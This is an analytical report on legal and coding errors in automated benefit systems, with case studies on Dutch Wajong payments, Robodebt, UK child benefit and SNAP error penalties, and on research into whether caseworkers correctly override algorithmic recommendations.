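The bankruptcy teams misread a rule that courts agree on, but in the Dutch Wajong case the mistake seems to have begun with the legislators. Pel attributes the roughly 700 incorrect payments after January 2021 to a single problem, a formula that didn't define "income", and suggests that developers or policy staff had misunderstood how it should work. In a letter to the lower house of parliament, *Brief van de Minister van Sociale Zaken en Werkgelegenheid* (Tweede Kamer, 2021), the minister describes two separate problems and blames neither on programmers.

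The 300 or so overpayments went to people with more than one kind of income. Some Wajong recipients work for a reduced wage because they can do less than a colleague in the same job. The new law introduced a "compensation factor", so that less of this reduced wage counts against their benefit. But some of these workers also had other income, such as unemployment benefit, and the law didn't specify clearly enough how to treat it. UWV applied the factor to that income too. In a few dozen cases the overpayment was more than 1,000 euros a month.

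The government's repair, in the Tweede Kamer's *Nota van wijziging* (2021), an amendment to a pending bill, splits income in two:

benefit per day = 0.7 × G − 0.7 × (CF × Ia + Io)

G is the base amount, CF the compensation factor, Ia the reduced wage and Io all other income. Take a recipient with a base amount of 100 euros a day, a reduced wage of 20 and unemployment benefit of 30, and set the factor at 0.6. (These numbers are invented, and the example leaves out a second formula that applies only when it gives a higher benefit.)

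- Factor applied to all income: 70 − 0.7 × (0.6 × 50) = 49 euros
- Factor applied to the wage only: 70 − 0.7 × (0.6 × 20 + 30) = 40.60 euros

The difference of 8.40 euros a day comes entirely from using one field where the rule needed two. It is debatable whether these decisions were legally wrong. If the original articles applied the factor to all income, UWV followed a badly drafted law. The minister believed that unclear wording had led UWV to apply the law differently from what legislators intended, and that the explanatory memorandum described that intention. Someone who knew the memorandum might therefore have spotted the problem before the first payment. They would still have needed the ministry to settle it, since a developer can't simply code what legislators probably meant.

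The roughly 400 underpayments had a different cause. Legislators had promised that nobody would be worse off under the new law and had created a guaranteed amount for existing recipients. For the people affected, who were in paid employment, this amount was lower than their benefit in December 2020. UWV had to raise it to the December figure and pay the difference.

The parliamentary record doesn't support Pel's claim that the mistakes came to light only after six months, which Pel takes as a possible sign that staff accept a computer's decisions too easily. In answer to questions members asked on 24 February 2021, the minister told the Tweede Kamer that there were already signs of the guarantee failing in some cases. The letter with the results followed on 5 July. Six months is roughly how long it took to report the size of the problem, and the letter doesn't give the date when anyone first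 noticed the overpayments.

The delay is also easier to understand because a caseworker who looked into a lower payment would have found a cause other than the new law about nineteen times out of twenty. Of more than 244,000 recipients, about 8,600 received less in January than in December, and only some 400 of them had lost out because of the new law. Most of the rest were self-employed people whose guaranteed amount UWV would calculate later.

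Correcting the overpayments took even longer. The statute had to change first, so UWV could not apply the corrected formula until 1 January 2022, a year after the law took effect. The minister decided not to reclaim the overpaid money in the meantime.

### Rules with no basis in law

Developers can also code a rule that legislators never made. A well-known case is the Colorado Benefits Management System, which the legal scholar Danielle Citron described in her 2008 article *Technological Due Process*. As Escher and colleagues retell it, applicants for food assistance had to say whether they were "beggars", a term that appeared in neither the statutes nor the administrative material that supplemented them.

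One strange question can't show how many decisions it affected, but it does point to a weakness in ordinary testing. A lawyer who derives test cases from the statute will check that the program applies each legal condition, and will have no reason to write a test about begging. To find an invented rule, somebody has to start from the screens and the code and look for the legal source of every question and condition. A condition with no source is suspect even if the program processes it without error.

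### Putting lawyers and caseworkers on the team

In both successful teams in the bankruptcy experiment, the partners tested each other's understanding before they settled on a design. In the mixed team, the law student read court decisions aloud and had the programmer explain what each file did. By the end they could discuss the tool in programming terms, and the law student wrote the final instructions as if-then statements. The other team was two computer scientists who disagreed about whether the debts were linked. One looked up the section, found an explanation by the National Consumer Law Center, a non-profit organisation, and persuaded the other.

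Pairs who split up the legal research had no such arguments, because each accepted whatever the other reported. This suggests that how people work together matters more than which degrees they hold, although two successes are weak evidence. Escher and colleagues note that lawyers in industry are often involved in projects but have only a minor role. The experiment gives little reason to expect that arrangement to work well.

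NAV brought in caseworkers as well as lawyers. It released some caseworkers from their daily work to join the project, while others could post questions and problems from their own cases on a digital platform. Developers, designers and lawyers then discussed the posts with the caseworkers on the team, who explained what their colleagues meant. This gives developers unusual cases they might not have thought of and lets them hear about faults once the system is in use. Geirbo and Røste conclude that working with caseworkers is crucial but difficult. They didn't count errors, so their study can't show whether NAV's method produced more accurate code.

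One of the computer scientists in the survey suggested a cheaper way to use a lawyer, which is to have the lawyer check all of the tool's possible outcomes, since there were only about ten. The three debts can occur in just eight combinations, four of which involve more than one debt. A law student who had written down the right advice for those eight before seeing the tool would very probably have caught most of the thirteen failures. The method doesn't scale to twenty facts, let alone thousands, but a lawyer can still apply it to one small group of rules at a time.

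### Coding the same rule twice

In independent double coding, two teams code the same provision without seeing each other's work. The teams run the same cases through both programs and investigate every difference. This makes it easier to check large numbers of cases, because a computer can compare a million pairs of answers and a lawyer has to look only at the disagreements.

Comparing two teams' readings of a rule doesn't catch an error when both teams make the same mistake. Suppose each team has a 10% chance of misreading a rule. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would be wrong only 1% of the time. But if the wording of 4% of rules would mislead any team in the same way, both would be wrong a little over 4% of the time, and in nearly all of those cases they would give the same wrong answer.

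The bankruptcy experiment gives some idea of the risk, although it didn't test double coding. The fifteen teams make 105 possible pairs. Both tools were wrong in 78 pairs, one was right in 26, and both were right in only one. Comparing outputs would have exposed the errors in the 26. Whether it would have exposed those in the 78 depends on how often two teams made the same error, which the published counts don't show. Escher and colleagues found that no error was peculiar to one type of team, so pairing a mixed team with a team of programmers would not have guaranteed different mistakes.

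Double coding looks more promising as a way to find unclear law. Escher and colleagues cite earlier work in which even speed limits led to different programs. If two teams had coded the Wajong formula, one might have applied the compensation factor to all income and the other to the reduced wage alone. Somebody would then have asked the ministry about the difference before any money went out. Double coding would not have exposed the problem if both teams had read "income" the same way.

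### Reading the code together

Merigoux argues that testing should be combined with a more direct check, in which lawyers and programmers read the code itself and imagine what could go wrong. Programmers already review each other's changes routinely, but most lawyers can't read ordinary code. Catala, a programming language that Merigoux helped to create, addresses this by placing each piece of code next to the article it implements and by letting programmers write a general rule and then its exceptions, as drafters do. A lawyer and a programmer can then work through the statute together, article by article. This is a form of pair programming, in which two people write code at one screen.

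In theory, this way of working would address several of the failures in the bankruptcy experiment. There would be no separate flowchart to misread, and the law student couldn't leave the testing to somebody else. A condition with no article beside it, such as the question about beggars, would be easy to notice. The most successful mixed team worked in nearly this way, using ordinary tools. But that is only one team, and Merigoux argues from how errors arise, without comparing error rates. A fair test would give the same benefit provision and the same amount of time to pairs with and without Catala, and have independent lawyers mark the results.

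Even if such a trial went well, a lawyer who believes that computers need sharp limits could still write an overly strict rule in any language. Two people who read an unclear article together may also settle on one meaning without noticing that another is possible. Pair programming lacks the independence that makes double coding useful, so an agency that could afford both would have reason to use both.

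### Language models that draft rule code

A developer can also paste a provision into a large language model and get a draft program back. The participants in the 2021 experiment didn't have today's models, so a repeat might go differently. Whether a model would reduce mistakes of law depends on which part of the work it is used for.

If a lawyer has already written a complete specification, the model only has to write the code, and a tester can check that code against the specification. If the specification has a gap, like the outlines that didn't make clear when to stop, the model may guess, as the human partners did. If the developer supplies only the statute, the model's code also contains a legal interpretation, which somebody has to check too. The computer scientists who took "undue hardship" from disability law had found a real definition of the phrase, but in the wrong statute. A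 model trained on both areas of law could plausibly make the same mistake, and a developer without legal training would be no more likely to notice it than they were.

Double coding takes little effort with a model, since a developer can ask for ten drafts as easily as one. Differences between the drafts may reveal an unclear provision, so they are worth investigating. Agreement between them is weaker evidence of a correct reading than agreement between two human teams, because drafts from one model are likely to share the same misreadings.

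Agencies that compare error rates for such models should check what the evaluators counted. All fifteen bankruptcy teams completed a tool, so a test of whether the code runs would have missed the thirteen failures. Scores based on sample claims can also mislead. Suppose a model's program for Anna's supplement gets 990 of 1,000 test claims right, an error rate of 1%. If the ten errors affect the only claimants in the sample who received holiday pay, the program is wrong for everyone who receives it. A useful evaluation would report how many rules the model got wrong and which claimants each error affects.

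## Deadlines, backlogs and savings targets in building and updating systems

Unlike the bankruptcy teams, who stopped because they thought they had finished, developers at a benefits agency may have to stop because a new law takes effect on 1 January. They can meet the date by analysing and testing less, or miss it and leave the old rule running after the law has changed. Managers who are short of staff or money can also drop a check that kept wrong results from reaching claimants. Ministers and senior officials can also choose a faulty rule deliberately and keep it after staff have warned them, so haste doesn't explain every error.

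### How time pressure affects software

Kuutila, Mäntylä and colleagues (2019), in *Time Pressure in Software Engineering*, reviewed 102 papers and compared those that had measured outcomes in companies or experiments. Seven found that time pressure made development more efficient, two found that it helped only up to a point, and two found that it made things worse. Nine papers found that quality fell under pressure and three that it rose, though two of those three results could easily be due to chance. Kuutila and colleagues conclude that small to medium pressure makes developers more efficient, but that pressure lowers quality, they suspect because developers spend less time on the work.

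Counting papers this way doesn't show how much quality is lost for a given gain in speed, but one of the experiments suggests that the loss can be small. Software testers under time pressure each found fewer defects in total but more per hour. The researchers calculated that several hurried testers, working separately, could find about as many defects as unhurried ones with 59% less effort, although somebody would have to sort out the duplicates. This only works for defects that at least one tester can recognise, so adding testers can't make up for a lack of legal knowledge.

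A telecom company's defect records show a similar pattern. Time pressure was the root cause of 40% of all defects. It caused 70% of algorithm defects, where the code carries out a requirement wrongly or inefficiently, but only 17% of functionality defects, where the software does something other than what the requirements ask for. Leaving the holiday-pay exclusion out of a specification is closer to the second type. If benefit software followed the same pattern, longer deadlines would prevent a larger share of faulty calculations than of misreadings of the law. This inference is tentative, because the figures come from one company and depend on somebody's judgement of what caused each defect.

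Developers in a hurry also skip steps. In a survey of 226 people, 75% named time pressure as an obstacle to reviewing code, making it the most common one. In other studies that Kuutila and colleagues cite, developers neglected requirements and documentation, stopped programming in pairs as a release approached, and cut off contact with future users. Much the same practices could catch a mistake of law, such as a lawyer and a programmer reading the code together or caseworkers reporting unusual cases. An agency that adopts them has to protect them in the last weeks before a release, when developers are most likely to drop them. One large software company did something similar by scheduling periods when all coding stopped, and the teams that had them kept to their schedules better.

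Studies disagree on whether pressure does more harm to people who know less. In a study of accounting, professionals did better under time pressure and students did worse. But in an experiment on software maintenance, participants with little knowledge gained more from pressure (16%) than those with a lot (6%). An agency therefore can't safely assume that its newest developers will suffer either most or least from a tight deadline.

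### When the law changes before the software does

*Reviewing Literature on Time Pressure in Software Engineering and Related Professions* (2017) suggests that time pressure may do less damage when developers can move a feature to the next release. A benefits agency can also postpone a system change, but the new law applies in the meantime.

Suppose six rule changes take effect on 1 January and the developers can finish two a month. Two of the old rules will run for one month too long, two for two months and two for three months, a total of 12 months. If the agency makes 100,000 decisions a year and each rule affects 5% of them, about 5,000 decisions will be wrong unless staff correct them by hand.

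The developers could skip testing and finish three changes a month. That would cut the total to nine months and the wrong decisions to 3,750. But if one of the six untested changes is faulty and nobody notices for six months, it adds another 2,500 wrong decisions, for a total of 6,250. With these invented numbers, skipping the tests leads to fewer wrong decisions than testing only if somebody finds the fault within three months.

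An agency would do better to automate the rules that affect the most people first and have caseworkers apply the others by hand until the software is ready. Van Engers and Boer (2011) warn in *Public Agility and Change in a Network Environment* that an agency risks backlogs and "unlawful action on a massive scale" if it doesn't adapt to a new law in time, at least with a temporary manual procedure. They describe how an immigration service might respond if legislators replaced a passport requirement with a more general duty to identify migrants, because some refugees have no passport. The service could keep the passport check in its fast computer-assisted procedure and handle people without a passport manually, on appeal. This saves the developers work, but those refugees then have to appeal to get what the law already allows.

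Van Engers and Boer also recommend explicit links between each legal source and the software that implements it. With these links, developers can look up which code an amendment affects instead of searching for it as the deadline approaches.

### Robodebt

Between 2016 and 2020 the Australian government used an automated system, known as Robodebt, to calculate and recover supposed overpayments of benefits. Moynihan's *Robodebt* puts the savings goal at A$4.77 billion. The system averaged people's income, as though they had earned the same amount throughout the period. This works for someone on a steady salary, but not for the many benefit recipients who have irregular or seasonal work.

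An invented benefit pays half the amount by which a person's monthly wages fall below 1,600 dollars. Someone earns 2,000 dollars a month from January to June and claims nothing. They have no wages from July to December and correctly receive 800 dollars a month. The software averages their wages over the year to 1,000 dollars a month, so it calculates that they should have received only 300 dollars a month from July. It then reports an overpayment of 500 dollars a month, or 3,000 dollars in total, although the person owes nothing. A tester who used only cases with steady wages would miss this error.

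The agency put the burden of proof on recipients. Its letters didn't say which period the supposed overpayment covered or give a telephone number for questions. If a recipient didn't respond after several notices, the agency registered the debt and could pass it to private collectors. Some people accidentally admitted to a debt because the website treated clicking "Next" at the end of a long legal text as consent. In the preface to the Royal Commission's 2023 report, reproduced in the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), the commissioner calls income averaging without other evidence "patently unreliable".

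According to a summary by APRA (2024), Australia's financial regulator, the commission found that the scheme gave inaccurate results and broke the income calculation provisions of the Social Security Act. Schneider writes in *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* that the report describes a scheme that people knew from the beginning to be inconsistent with social security law. The New Daily (2023) reports evidence to the inquiry that officials had ignored advice about the scheme's legality. The breach therefore differs from the misunderstandings in the bankruptcy experiment.

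Moynihan writes that front-line compliance officers also raised the problem in early 2016, verbally and in writing, and that the agency's leadership dismissed their warnings. The Australian Council of Social Service asked the government to suspend the scheme that December. An ombudsman's investigation, two Senate inquiries and a series of tribunal cases followed, but the scheme continued until after the Federal Court ruled against it in 2019. Nearly 381,000 people received compensation or had their debts reduced to zero. Moynihan gives the settlement as A$1.8 billion, but The New Daily reports A$1.2 billion.

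Haste explains some of this. Senior officials set concerns aside because they felt pressure to "just get it done", and they might have considered those concerns more carefully if the launch had been slower. But the government chose to measure success by gross savings and to treat silence as agreement, and it kept the scheme for years after the warnings. Giving programmers more time would not have changed any of that, because the averaging was part of the policy. Better-informed caseworkers wouldn't have helped much either, since staff had already found the error but had no power to stop it from affecting later cases.

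### UK child benefit and the missing payroll check

HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, pays child benefit to about 6.9 million families. Claimants generally have to live in the UK, but HMRC had no reliable way of finding those who had moved abroad without telling it. In 2024 it ran a pilot in which the Home Office matched claimants with international travel data. According to the National Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), HMRC knew that these data could not establish where somebody lived. For instance, they record intended journeys, so a family that cancelled a trip could appear to have left the country.

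Experienced staff therefore first checked the Pay As You Earn (PAYE) payroll tax records for signs that the claimant was still working in the UK. This removed 12% of the matches before HMRC contacted anyone. But for the full rollout in August 2025, HMRC couldn't get the experienced compliance staff it had planned to use. It brought in temporary staff, judged the PAYE check too complicated for them, and moved it to the end of the enquiry without a formal risk assessment. HMRC suspended payments as soon as it opened an enquiry, so a parent whose payroll record would have resolved the enquiry lost the benefit while it ran.

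| | Pilot, 2024 | First rollout, 2025 | Second rollout, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAYE check | Before contact | End of the enquiry | Before contact |
| Suspension of payments | Immediately | Immediately | After a month to send evidence |
| Ineligible claimants | 61% of enquiries | 39% of enquiries | Almost half of the first 650 or so closed |

HMRC opened about 23,800 enquiries in the first rollout. By 27 July 2026, it had confirmed that about 14,400 of these claimants were eligible and 9,300 were ineligible, with 100 cases still open, according to a letter from its chief executive to the House of Commons Treasury Committee (Marks, 2026). In Northern Ireland, 744 of 826 claimants were eligible. Some people there had flown out and come home over the land border from the Republic of Ireland, so the travel data showed a departure but no return.

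The missing PAYE check probably explains only a minority of the suspensions of eligible claimants. If it had removed 12% of the matches again, it would have spared about 2,900 of the 14,400 families, or a fifth. The true number may differ, because HMRC had also widened the search from the past 12 months to the past five years. Most of the other families lost payments because HMRC had decided to suspend payments before making enquiries, as it had in the pilot. The Detail's *HMRC child benefit crackdown under investigation after thousands of families wrongly targeted* reports that an internal document justified this partly as a way to prompt people to get in touch. HMRC moved the PAYE check because of the staff shortage, but the harm to eligible families also depended on its earlier decision to suspend payments first.

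HMRC fixed the process much faster than the Australian government did. Within two to four weeks of the first signs of trouble, it had introduced a simplified PAYE check and begun reinstating some payments automatically. This speed suggests that HMRC might have found a simpler version before the rollout if anyone had assessed the risk. HMRC estimates that the first rollout saved £60 million, compared with the £128 million it had initially assumed for the year.

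At the end of December 2025, HMRC had found 8% of the closed cases in the first rollout ineligible, and two months later the figure was 41%. The cases that close first can evidently be quite unlike the rest, so the early figure of "almost half" for the second rollout may also change a good deal as HMRC works through the 4,100 or so new enquiries.

### Penalties for errors in US food assistance

In the United States, the federal government is pressing states to make fewer errors while giving them new rules to apply. The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP) helps roughly 36 million people buy food. The states run it, and until now the federal government has paid for all the benefits. The One Big Beautiful Bill Act of July 2025 extended SNAP's work requirements. In May 2026, state and local agencies were still scrambling to comply, according to Government Executive (2026). From October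 2027, the same law will make most states with a payment error rate of 6% or more pay part of the cost of benefits.

The payment error rate includes overpayments and underpayments, most of them unintentional. The US Department of Agriculture (USDA, 2026) announced a national rate of 10.62% for the 2025 fiscal year. A state will pay 5% of benefit costs if its rate is between 6% and 8%, 10% if it is between 8% and 10%, and 15% if it is higher. A state whose residents receive $1 billion a year in benefits would therefore pay an extra $50 million a year if its rate rose from 9.9% to 10.1%. Based on 2025 rates, 35 states may have to pay in the first year, according to Brookings' *SNAP payment error rates by state*.

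States with the highest error rates are allowed to pay later, so a state can gain financially from making more errors. Florida's 2025 rate was 12.97%, just under the 13.33% that qualifies for a delay, and the state faced a bill of about a billion dollars. But states can use their 2026 rate instead. WLRN's *Increasing SNAP error rates could be good news for Florida (really)* (2026) explains that Florida won't have to pay until the 2030 fiscal year if its final 2026 rate is at least 13.33%. Its unofficial average up to May 2026 was 14.61%.

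Congress may still postpone the payments for everyone. The Republican chairman of the Senate Agriculture Committee has proposed a one-year delay, and its senior Democrat wants at least two years, according to International Business Times UK's *'I Could Lose My Market'*. They are negotiating over a farm bill that Congress had still not passed on 4 December 2026. Wyant (2026) reported that day in *Clock is ticking on Farm Bill 2.0* that SNAP funding remained in dispute.

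Many states have responded by adding checks. Indiana funded 65 positions for a team that reviews cases before the state authorises benefits, and its error rate fell from 9.77% to 6.06%. Arizona began continuously comparing recipients' income with wage data from employers, and its rate fell from 10.80% to 6.48%. These figures come from the Cato Institute's *States Are Working to Reduce SNAP Payment Errors*, which argues against a delay. The 2026 rates are preliminary, and the federal government hasn't verified them. Both states made several changes at once, so it's unclear which one worked.

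Other states are buying software, some of it based on machine learning, to look for mistakes in cases. Blake, in *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift*, describes four examples:

| State | Tool and cost | Results so far |
|---|---|---|
| Michigan | MiCARA, which combines AI with rules-based indicators | 17,500 reviews in three months, $150,000 in potential errors |
| Nevada | SAS risk scores, about $1 million | $130,000 in monthly overpayments, according to the vendor |
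| West Virginia | The same SAS product, nearly $900,000 | Not fully in operation until early 2027 |
| Florida | Machine-learning analysis, $4 million | None yet |

Michigan's result averages less than nine dollars in potential errors per review. The state hasn't disclosed how often MiCARA flags correct cases, so outsiders can't tell how much time its caseworkers spend on false alarms. Officials in Michigan, Nevada and West Virginia say caseworkers still make the decisions.

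Some of these tools are too late for the first deadline. The 2026 fiscal year, the last that can count towards a state's initial share, ended on 30 September. Florida signed its contract on 11 September, and West Virginia's system still isn't fully running. WLRN's *Florida SNAP error rates are on the rise* (2026) suggests that Florida's effort to lower errors has raised them. Its figures end in May, more than three months before the state hired the vendor, so they don't measure the software's effect.

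The main error rate also leaves out eligible people whom the state wrongly denies SNAP, since the government measures those mistakes separately. Virginia no longer accepts applicants' own statements of their income and expenses, and its preliminary error rate has fallen from 12.32% to 8.64%. Some of that improvement may come from more accurate payments. But if eligible people lose their benefits because they can't produce the documents in time, the main rate won't include those cases.

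## Whether experienced caseworkers catch wrong output

When officials in Michigan, Nevada and West Virginia say that caseworkers still make the decisions, they are relying on those caseworkers to notice when the software is wrong. Experience could teach caseworkers enough to recognize a wrong output and give them the confidence to override it. They need both, because a caseworker who lacks confidence may let a known error through, while a confident one who knows too little may override the software when it is right.

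### When overriding does harm

The share of wrong outputs that a caseworker corrects is the chance of recognising one (k) multiplied by the chance of then acting on it (w). Against this stand the correct outputs that the caseworker replaces with something wrong (f). If e is the share of outputs that are wrong to begin with:

share wrong after review = e × (1 − k × w) + (1 − e) × f

In an invented example, software produces 10,000 outputs, of which 200 (2%) are wrong. New caseworkers recognise 30% of the errors and act on half of those, so they correct 30 and leave 170. Experienced caseworkers recognise 60% and act on 90% of those, so they correct 108 and leave 92. But if they also wrongly change 2% of the 9,800 correct outputs, they add 196 errors, for a total of 288, which is more than the 200 there would have been if nobody had checked.

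With these numbers, the experienced group corrects more errors than it introduces only if it changes fewer than about 1.1% of correct outputs to wrong ones. If half of all outputs were wrong, the limit would be 54%. A level of distrust that reduces errors in an experiment with many wrong outputs can therefore increase them in an office where the software is nearly always right.

### Immigration cases with half the suggestions wrong

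In *Will Algorithms Blind People?* (2020), Janssen, Hartog and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind with both a rules-based tool and a learned one. They built the cases from Dutch asylum and residence permit applications whose decisions nobody had contested, so that each case had a right answer. Participants read the applicable legislation and then granted or refused 30 applications.

In one condition, participants had no support. In another, they saw a suggestion from the rules-based tool ("business rules" in the paper) and could look up the rules and data behind it. In the third, they saw a suggestion from a machine-learning model with an estimate of how certain it was. Half the suggestions were wrong in both supported conditions, and nobody told participants how many errors to expect. Some were rule errors, where the rules left out an exception or didn't fit the context, and others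 were case errors, where the researchers had entered wrong data.

The researchers couldn't recruit enough officials at the Dutch immigration service, so most participants were master's students on programmes that prepare people for government work. The "experienced" ones were international students, who had been through a Dutch application themselves. The average numbers of correct decisions out of 30 were:

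| | No support | Machine learning | Business rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not experienced | 21.20 (71%) | 23.13 (77%) | 24.33 (81%) |
| Experienced | 25.20 (84%) | 26.17 (87%) | 27.27 (91%) |
| Difference | 4.00 | 3.04 | 2.94 |

In the experiment by Janssen and colleagues, experienced students did better in every condition, and their lead was, if anything, largest when there was no algorithm to correct. The effect of experience did not differ significantly between conditions (p = 0.868). These results support a weaker claim than the paper's conclusion that experienced people were better at detecting the algorithms' mistakes. The experienced students may simply have known more about immigration decisions.

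The paper doesn't report separate results for the wrong suggestions, but the average number of mistakes gives a minimum for how many the students rejected. Inexperienced students using business rules averaged 5.67 mistakes, and experienced students averaged 2.73. If each average covers 15 wrong suggestions, the inexperienced students must have rejected at least 62% of them and the experienced students at least 82%. Neither group followed the software blindly, although almost everyone missed something.

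Support helped, which is surprising because a yes-or-no suggestion that is wrong half the time is no more informative than a coin toss. The improvement probably had other causes. The business rules showed participants which conditions mattered and which data the system had used. The model's certainty may have helped them decide which suggestions to doubt, and having to judge somebody else's answer may have made them read more closely.

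The paper also gives its sample inconsistently, as 30 experienced and inexperienced participants "in total" in one place and as 180 in another. If the same students worked in all three conditions, the published tests are unreliable because they treat the 180 scores as independent. Experience as an applicant is also very different from ten years of deciding applications. A few civil servants took part and did about as well as the students, but there were too few of them for a statistical comparison.

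### When other evidence contradicts the score

In the three experiments in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2022), participants had the contradictory evidence on the screen, whereas the students had to work out for themselves that a suggestion was wrong. Participants played members of a Dutch school board who had to choose which of three new teachers to let go. They saw a short written evaluation of each teacher and a score from 1 to 10 predicting the teacher's future performance. The researchers described the scores as 95% accurate, and told half the participants that they came from a machine-learning algorithm and the other half that they came from consultants.

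The teacher with the lowest score never had the worst written evaluation, so participants had to decide which source to believe. The last two columns give the share who dismissed the teacher with the lowest score:

| Date | Participants | Score from algorithm | Score from consultants |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2020 | 605 citizens | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| March 2020 | 904 citizens | 10.8% | 9.5% |
| February 2021 | 1,345 civil servants | 4.8% | 8.6% |

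None of the experiments found a general tendency to trust an algorithm more than a person. The differences in the first two could easily be due to chance, and the civil servants trusted the algorithm less. But they answered a month after the Dutch government resigned over the childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority had used a learning algorithm to select families for fraud checks, with nationality among its criteria. A third of the civil servants mentioned the scandal when asked for an example of a public body using algorithms. Among the 498 who didn't know that public bodies used algorithms, the gap was smaller (6.9% against 8.8%) and could be due to chance.

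Hearing about a failure can evidently make officials more willing to override. These experiments can't show whether it also makes their overrides better, because there was no correct choice of which teacher to dismiss. The tool was also hypothetical and not rules-based, and Alon-Barkat and Busuioc didn't analyse length of service.

Whether people override an algorithm's output can also depend on whom the decision affects. In the second experiment, 12.3% of participants followed the low score when the teacher had a Moroccan surname, compared with 8.6% when she had a Dutch one. The pattern reversed among the civil servants: 5.0% followed the score when the surname was Moroccan and 8.3% when it was Dutch. The scandal may have made them more alert to discrimination, or they may have given the answer they thought looked best.

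Call workers at the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, received some wrong risk scores while handling real reports. They decide which reports of possible neglect or abuse to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a statistical tool that scores each report from 1 to 20 for the risk of later harm-related events, such as a child's removal from home. If the predicted risk of removal is high enough, the tool marks the report for "mandatory" investigation, and staff need a supervisor's approval to drop it.

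For a time, a fault in the database queries filled some of the tool's inputs with zeros, so staff saw incorrect scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with what staff did, using 11,802 reports from before and after the tool's launch.

Staff investigated 66% of all the reports that the tool flagged as mandatory, but only 57% of those it flagged by mistake, so they could partly tell which flags were wrong. They were better at spotting scores that were too low. Of the reports that showed a score between 11 and 15, staff investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the rest.

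Staff seem to have been right to depart from the tool in these cases. When social workers visited the families, they opened a case for more than half of the first group, compared with 15% of the rest. This is better evidence of whether overrides were right than most studies have, although it is one official's judgement of another's decision. Nobody visited the families whose reports staff dropped, so there is no similar check on whether staff were right to overrule a high score.

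The staff could hear the call and look up the correct records, so they didn't have to rely on the faulty score. They had also learned to assess reports before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues didn't measure individual experience, but they think this background may have helped.

Even so, staff compensated for the fault in individual reports, apparently without identifying it. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that staff might have identified it if the tool had displayed its inputs, although they might also have trusted the display and stopped looking at the original records. The equivalent in a rules-based benefit system would be caseworkers correcting Anna's payment without discovering that the code counts everybody's holiday pay.

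### Long service and the readiness to override

In 2012, Sweden's public employment service introduced a statistical tool that estimated each jobseeker's risk of long-term unemployment and advised on who needed early help finding work. Caseworkers could depart from its recommendation but had to explain why in writing. Assadi and Lundin (2015), in *Tenure and street-level bureaucrats*, surveyed a random sample of caseworkers in late 2013 and used about 1,500 replies.

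With each additional year in the job, caseworkers were about half a percentage point less likely to use the tool always or almost always. They were also less likely, by about the same amount, to consider its recommendation carefully and to follow it in more than half of cases. Someone with twenty years' service was therefore about ten points less likely than a newcomer to use the tool that often. The decline was steady over a whole career and steeper among men. The chance of using the tool always or almost always fell by 1.1 points a year for men and 0.4 for women.

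Interviews with 23 caseworkers suggested that long service changed how they judged their own ability. One senior caseworker said that if they thought a jobseeker needed help, "the outcome of the tool doesn't matter". One newcomer said she would refuse early help, even if she thought the person needed it, unless she had something to back up her view. More confidence might make her willing to act on her own judgement. But Assadi and Lundin measured only what caseworkers said they did, and the survey can't show whether the seniors or the tool were right.

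*Prediction versus Discretion* (Rambjer, 2025) compared the decisions of 892 caseworkers at the same agency with the recommendations of a later tool. The tool used 26 facts to predict who would find work within six months, and recommended either independent job search or a support programme. It was not very accurate. According to the agency, it classified 68% of outcomes correctly, compared with 57% for random classification.

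Caseworkers departed from the tool's recommendation in 13.5% of about 130,000 decisions in 2022. Jobseekers picked a meeting time without knowing which caseworker they would get, which in effect assigned them to caseworkers at random. Rambjer could therefore compare the jobseekers of caseworkers who often departed from the recommendation with those of caseworkers who seldom did. Compared with never departing, departing at the average rate lowered jobseekers' full-time employment after six months by 1.4 percentage points. After twelve months the effect on employment was no longer statistically significant, though earnings were still about 3% lower.

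Only a fifth of caseworkers were more reliable than the tool at sending help to those with the worst prospects. Overrides did have one benefit, which was to narrow the gap between immigrants and natives. The tool recommended programmes to 16.1% of immigrants and 6.6% of natives, a larger gap than the difference in their prospects justified. After caseworkers had decided, the figures were 15.3% and 12.7%, but employment among natives fell.

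The average hides big differences between overrides. When caseworkers let someone search alone despite a recommendation for job search assistance, they had to record a reason. Rambjer compared how many of these people found full-time work with an estimate of 55.6% for jobseekers in general:

| Reason for the override | Jobseekers | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Already working or about to start a job | 1,164 | +23.5 |
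| Good chance of finding work, in the caseworker's view | 502 | +6.8 |
| Already getting help paid for by employer and union | 295 | −16.5 |
| Ineligible because they sit on a company's board | 448 | −17.5 |
| Declined the programme | 195 | −32.0 |

The comparison is rough, because people in line for job search assistance had usually been out of work longer than average. Still, the most successful overrides were based on a simple fact the caseworker could learn in the meeting. Overrides based on the caseworker's own forecast did moderately well, and those made because the jobseeker was reluctant did badly.

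The company-board cases show why employment is a poor measure of legal correctness. If the rules exclude these people from the programme, the override was right even though few of them found work. Most overrides in a benefits office would also concern what the rules require, so evidence about forecasts is of little use in judging them.

Caseworkers who outperformed the tool had served about as long and earned about as much as the others, but they followed its recommendations more often. The scores for individual caseworkers are noisy, and some are based on little more than a hundred cases, so a modest effect of experience could have gone unnoticed.

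One plausible explanation is that caseworkers get little feedback. Jobseekers at this agency have no assigned caseworker, a different person may take each follow-up meeting, and local offices take over those who enter programmes. A caseworker can therefore make thousands of assessments but seldom learn how they turned out. Years of working this way would make caseworkers more confident, but not necessarily better at judging cases.

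### Experts who trust a reliable system

Expertise doesn't prevent automation bias. Much of the original research was on pilots and clinicians, who have far more training than the students and survey participants in the Dutch experiments. De-Arteaga and colleagues review research in which pilots in highly automated cockpits relied on automated cues instead of looking for information themselves. Some of the studies they cite found that experience and confidence contribute to automation bias.

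Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the difference arises because pilots and clinicians use reliable automation every day and have good reason to trust it, whereas participants in their own study saw an unfamiliar score only once. The researchers expect officials to defer more as they get used to systems that perform well. Experience using a system may therefore have the opposite effect from experience deciding cases.

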